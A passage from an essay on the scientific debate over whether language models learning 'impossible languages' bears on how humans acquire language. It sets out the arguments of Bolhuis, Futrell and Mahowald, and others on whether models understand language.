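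Bolhuis and colleagues object that the models did worst on randomly shuffled text, which has no structure and so isn't a language. Citing the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, they say that the other differences were small or absent and could reflect the general complexity of the altered languages. The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the study hadn't compared impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. That comparison matters because a model might find a counting rule hard simply because it involves words that are far apart. Futrell and Mahowald would accept that explanation. They think models learn language well partly because they favour patterns among nearby words, a preference that suits human languages but isn't specific to language.

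Bolhuis and colleagues also cite two studies in which models learned backward English about as well as normal English. Reversal is an odd test because it keeps the words of each phrase together and every word the same distance from the words it depends on. A learner that relied on phrases would still find most of them intact.

The evidence from people is also not clear enough to support the argument. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught adults real rules of Italian and invented rules that depended on counting. Broca's area, a part of the brain involved in language, responded differently to the two kinds. But Futrell and Mahowald point out that people learned the impossible rules about as quickly and accurately as the real ones. Bolhuis and colleagues could answer that adults can work out such rules as puzzles, while children acquiring a first language can't learn them. That may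 be true, but a model's success with an impossible language still doesn't distinguish it from adults, who can master one too.

### Explaining human language and understanding it

Even a decisive result about impossible languages would be little evidence about whether models understand language. A model that learned backward English as easily as normal English would be a poor model of how children learn, but it might still understand a request to close the window. A grammar book may describe English very well without understanding any of it. Futrell and Mahowald hold that linguists' theories still describe human language better than models do, but they find it hard to maintain that the best current models don't understand language at all.

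Bolhuis and colleagues claim that hierarchical structures determine meaning and that language models don't form them. These claims are the part of their argument most relevant to understanding. If both were true, models would have trouble working out who did what to whom in a complicated sentence. But researchers can test the second claim by examining networks, and the evidence that Futrell and Mahowald cite counts against it.

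One commentator, Philip Resnik, warned that systems can do the same thing by very different means. Sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by listening for echoes, so a dolphin biologist shouldn't assume that sharks work the same way. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin biologists would still learn a lot from studying sharks. Both animals count as finding prey, because finding prey is defined by its result. Lupyan thinks that using language is also defined by its result. Searle and Block think that understanding and intelligence also depend on how a system produces its answers, though Block's Martian example shows that the method needn't be human.
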